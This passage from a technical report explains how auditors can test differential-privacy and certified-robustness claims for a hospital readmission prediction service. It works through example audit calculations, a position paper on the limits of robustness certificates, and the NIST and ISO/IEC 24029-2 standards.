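An auditor can attack the service to look for mistakes in any of these proofs. The supplier's privacy proof should hold for every seed, so the auditor can fix the seed and compare the service with and without one patient.

Suppose the auditor chooses a patient whose five admissions are in five different parts. For some input, 52 networks vote "readmission" with this patient's records and 47 without them. The service then answers "readmission" 55.0% of the time with the records and 42.6% without them. The auditor asks 10,000 times in each case and allows a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate. If the observed rates match these probabilities, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 54.0% with the records and at most 43.5% without them. The ratio of these bounds is 1.24, so ε must be at least ln 1.24, or about 0.2. This refutes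 the claim that ε = 0.1 protects each patient.

The true worst case is 0.5, so the audit found less than half of the possible loss. If the auditor had chosen a patient with one admission, whose record moved the vote from 51 to 52, the same test would have given a lower bound of about 0.01, and the claim would have looked safe.

A low audit result can mean that the auditor's attack was weak or that the proven bound is loose. Sosnin and colleagues mention audits of both kinds of private learning. Some found a gap between what attackers achieved and what differential privacy allows, and a recent audit suggested that the privacy analyses of private prediction are not tight. These findings don't justify a supplier advertising the lower number, because someone may find a better attack.

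Adversarial attacks have the same limits. If a deterministic verifier certifies an input, one adversarial example within r proves a fault in the verifier, its arithmetic or the deployed network. For the smoothed networks, one false certificate proves little, because up to 100 of the 100,000 certificates would be expected to be false at 99.9% confidence each. If the supplier claims 99% confidence that all of them hold, even one clear counterexample is strong evidence against that claim. An attack that finds no counterexample proves neither claim.

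### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and an input that someone has already manipulated can also have a certificate.

For example, the lender's network gives a customer who earns 45 the answer "low" with a radius of 5. If the customer falsely reports 75, the answer is "high" with a larger radius of 25. In the readmission case, 49 of the 700 patients with certified votes have the wrong majority label, and the certificate makes that label harder to change.

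Cullen and colleagues add that only trusted users should see certificates, because a certificate can help an attacker by showing where not to search. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal a defender can act on. This is awkward for a combined system, since abstaining when there is no certificate is what leaked training data above.

What a certificate guarantees also depends on the distance measure. With 20 features, an L2 radius of 0.2 lets one feature change by 0.2, but if all of them change by the same amount, each can move by only 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. The theorem from Cullen and colleagues therefore still guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.045, so they overstate the problem when they write that an attacker who uses a different measure can negate any certificate.

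Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" can create false confidence and lead developers to neglect other defences. The second is that these tools are still meant for specialists, so wider communication can wait. They reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that others in an organisation may overestimate what a certificate covers.

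Both replies concern how people use certificates, and a good claim sheet partly addresses them. The guarantee still holds for a patient whose true features have a correct, certified label, provided that the attacker moves those features by no more than r. But the service can't tell from the submitted features whether a patient meets these conditions. Certified accuracy on clean test data is therefore useful evidence, but a certificate attached to a live query gives little evidence of whether that query is honest.

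Cullen and colleagues also want developers to explain what a radius means for the data at hand. The auditor could measure the distances between test patients with opposite outcomes. If two such patients are only 0.15 apart, any classifier certified at r = 0.2 around either one must give both the same label, so one label will be wrong.

### What the standards ask for

NIST finalized its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, replacing the 2023 draft. NIST says the changes make the language more precise. The final version keeps the draft's central idea, a pyramid of factors that a privacy guarantee relies on.

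The draft arranges the components of a privacy claim in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The lower levels cover the algorithm's correctness, its accuracy and bias, side channels such as timing, security and access control, assumptions about attackers, the kinds of query allowed, and how the organisation collects data. Near and Darais write that evaluating a claim means examining every component, since each depends on those below it. For example, if a thief copies the raw admission records, the ε of the readmission service is irrelevant. The draft describes itself as a first step towards a standard that would make certification possible, so a supplier is wrong to call its product "NIST-certified" on the basis of it.

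NIST (2025) has also proposed a public registry of differential privacy deployments with a common format for describing them. The registry would let an auditor compare a supplier's sheet with those of similar services.

The relevant standard for robustness proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which the British standards body's catalogue still listed as current in August 2026. It requires a stability claim to state at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected to hold. The property must hold across the stated domain, not just on a set of examples. Under the standard, a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples, and the result can be a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Comparing two networks requires the same task, domain and objective.

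Under these rules, "r = 0.2" is not an adequate claim. The supplier would have to describe the 20 features and their permitted values, name the 700 neighbourhoods and state that 90 networks keep the same vote throughout each one. The draft third part would add checks after deployment, at intervals that depend on the risk. Voting on that draft had closed by June 2026.

Neither document covers both guarantees, so the auditor still has to check that the two sets of evidence describe the system the hospital will use.
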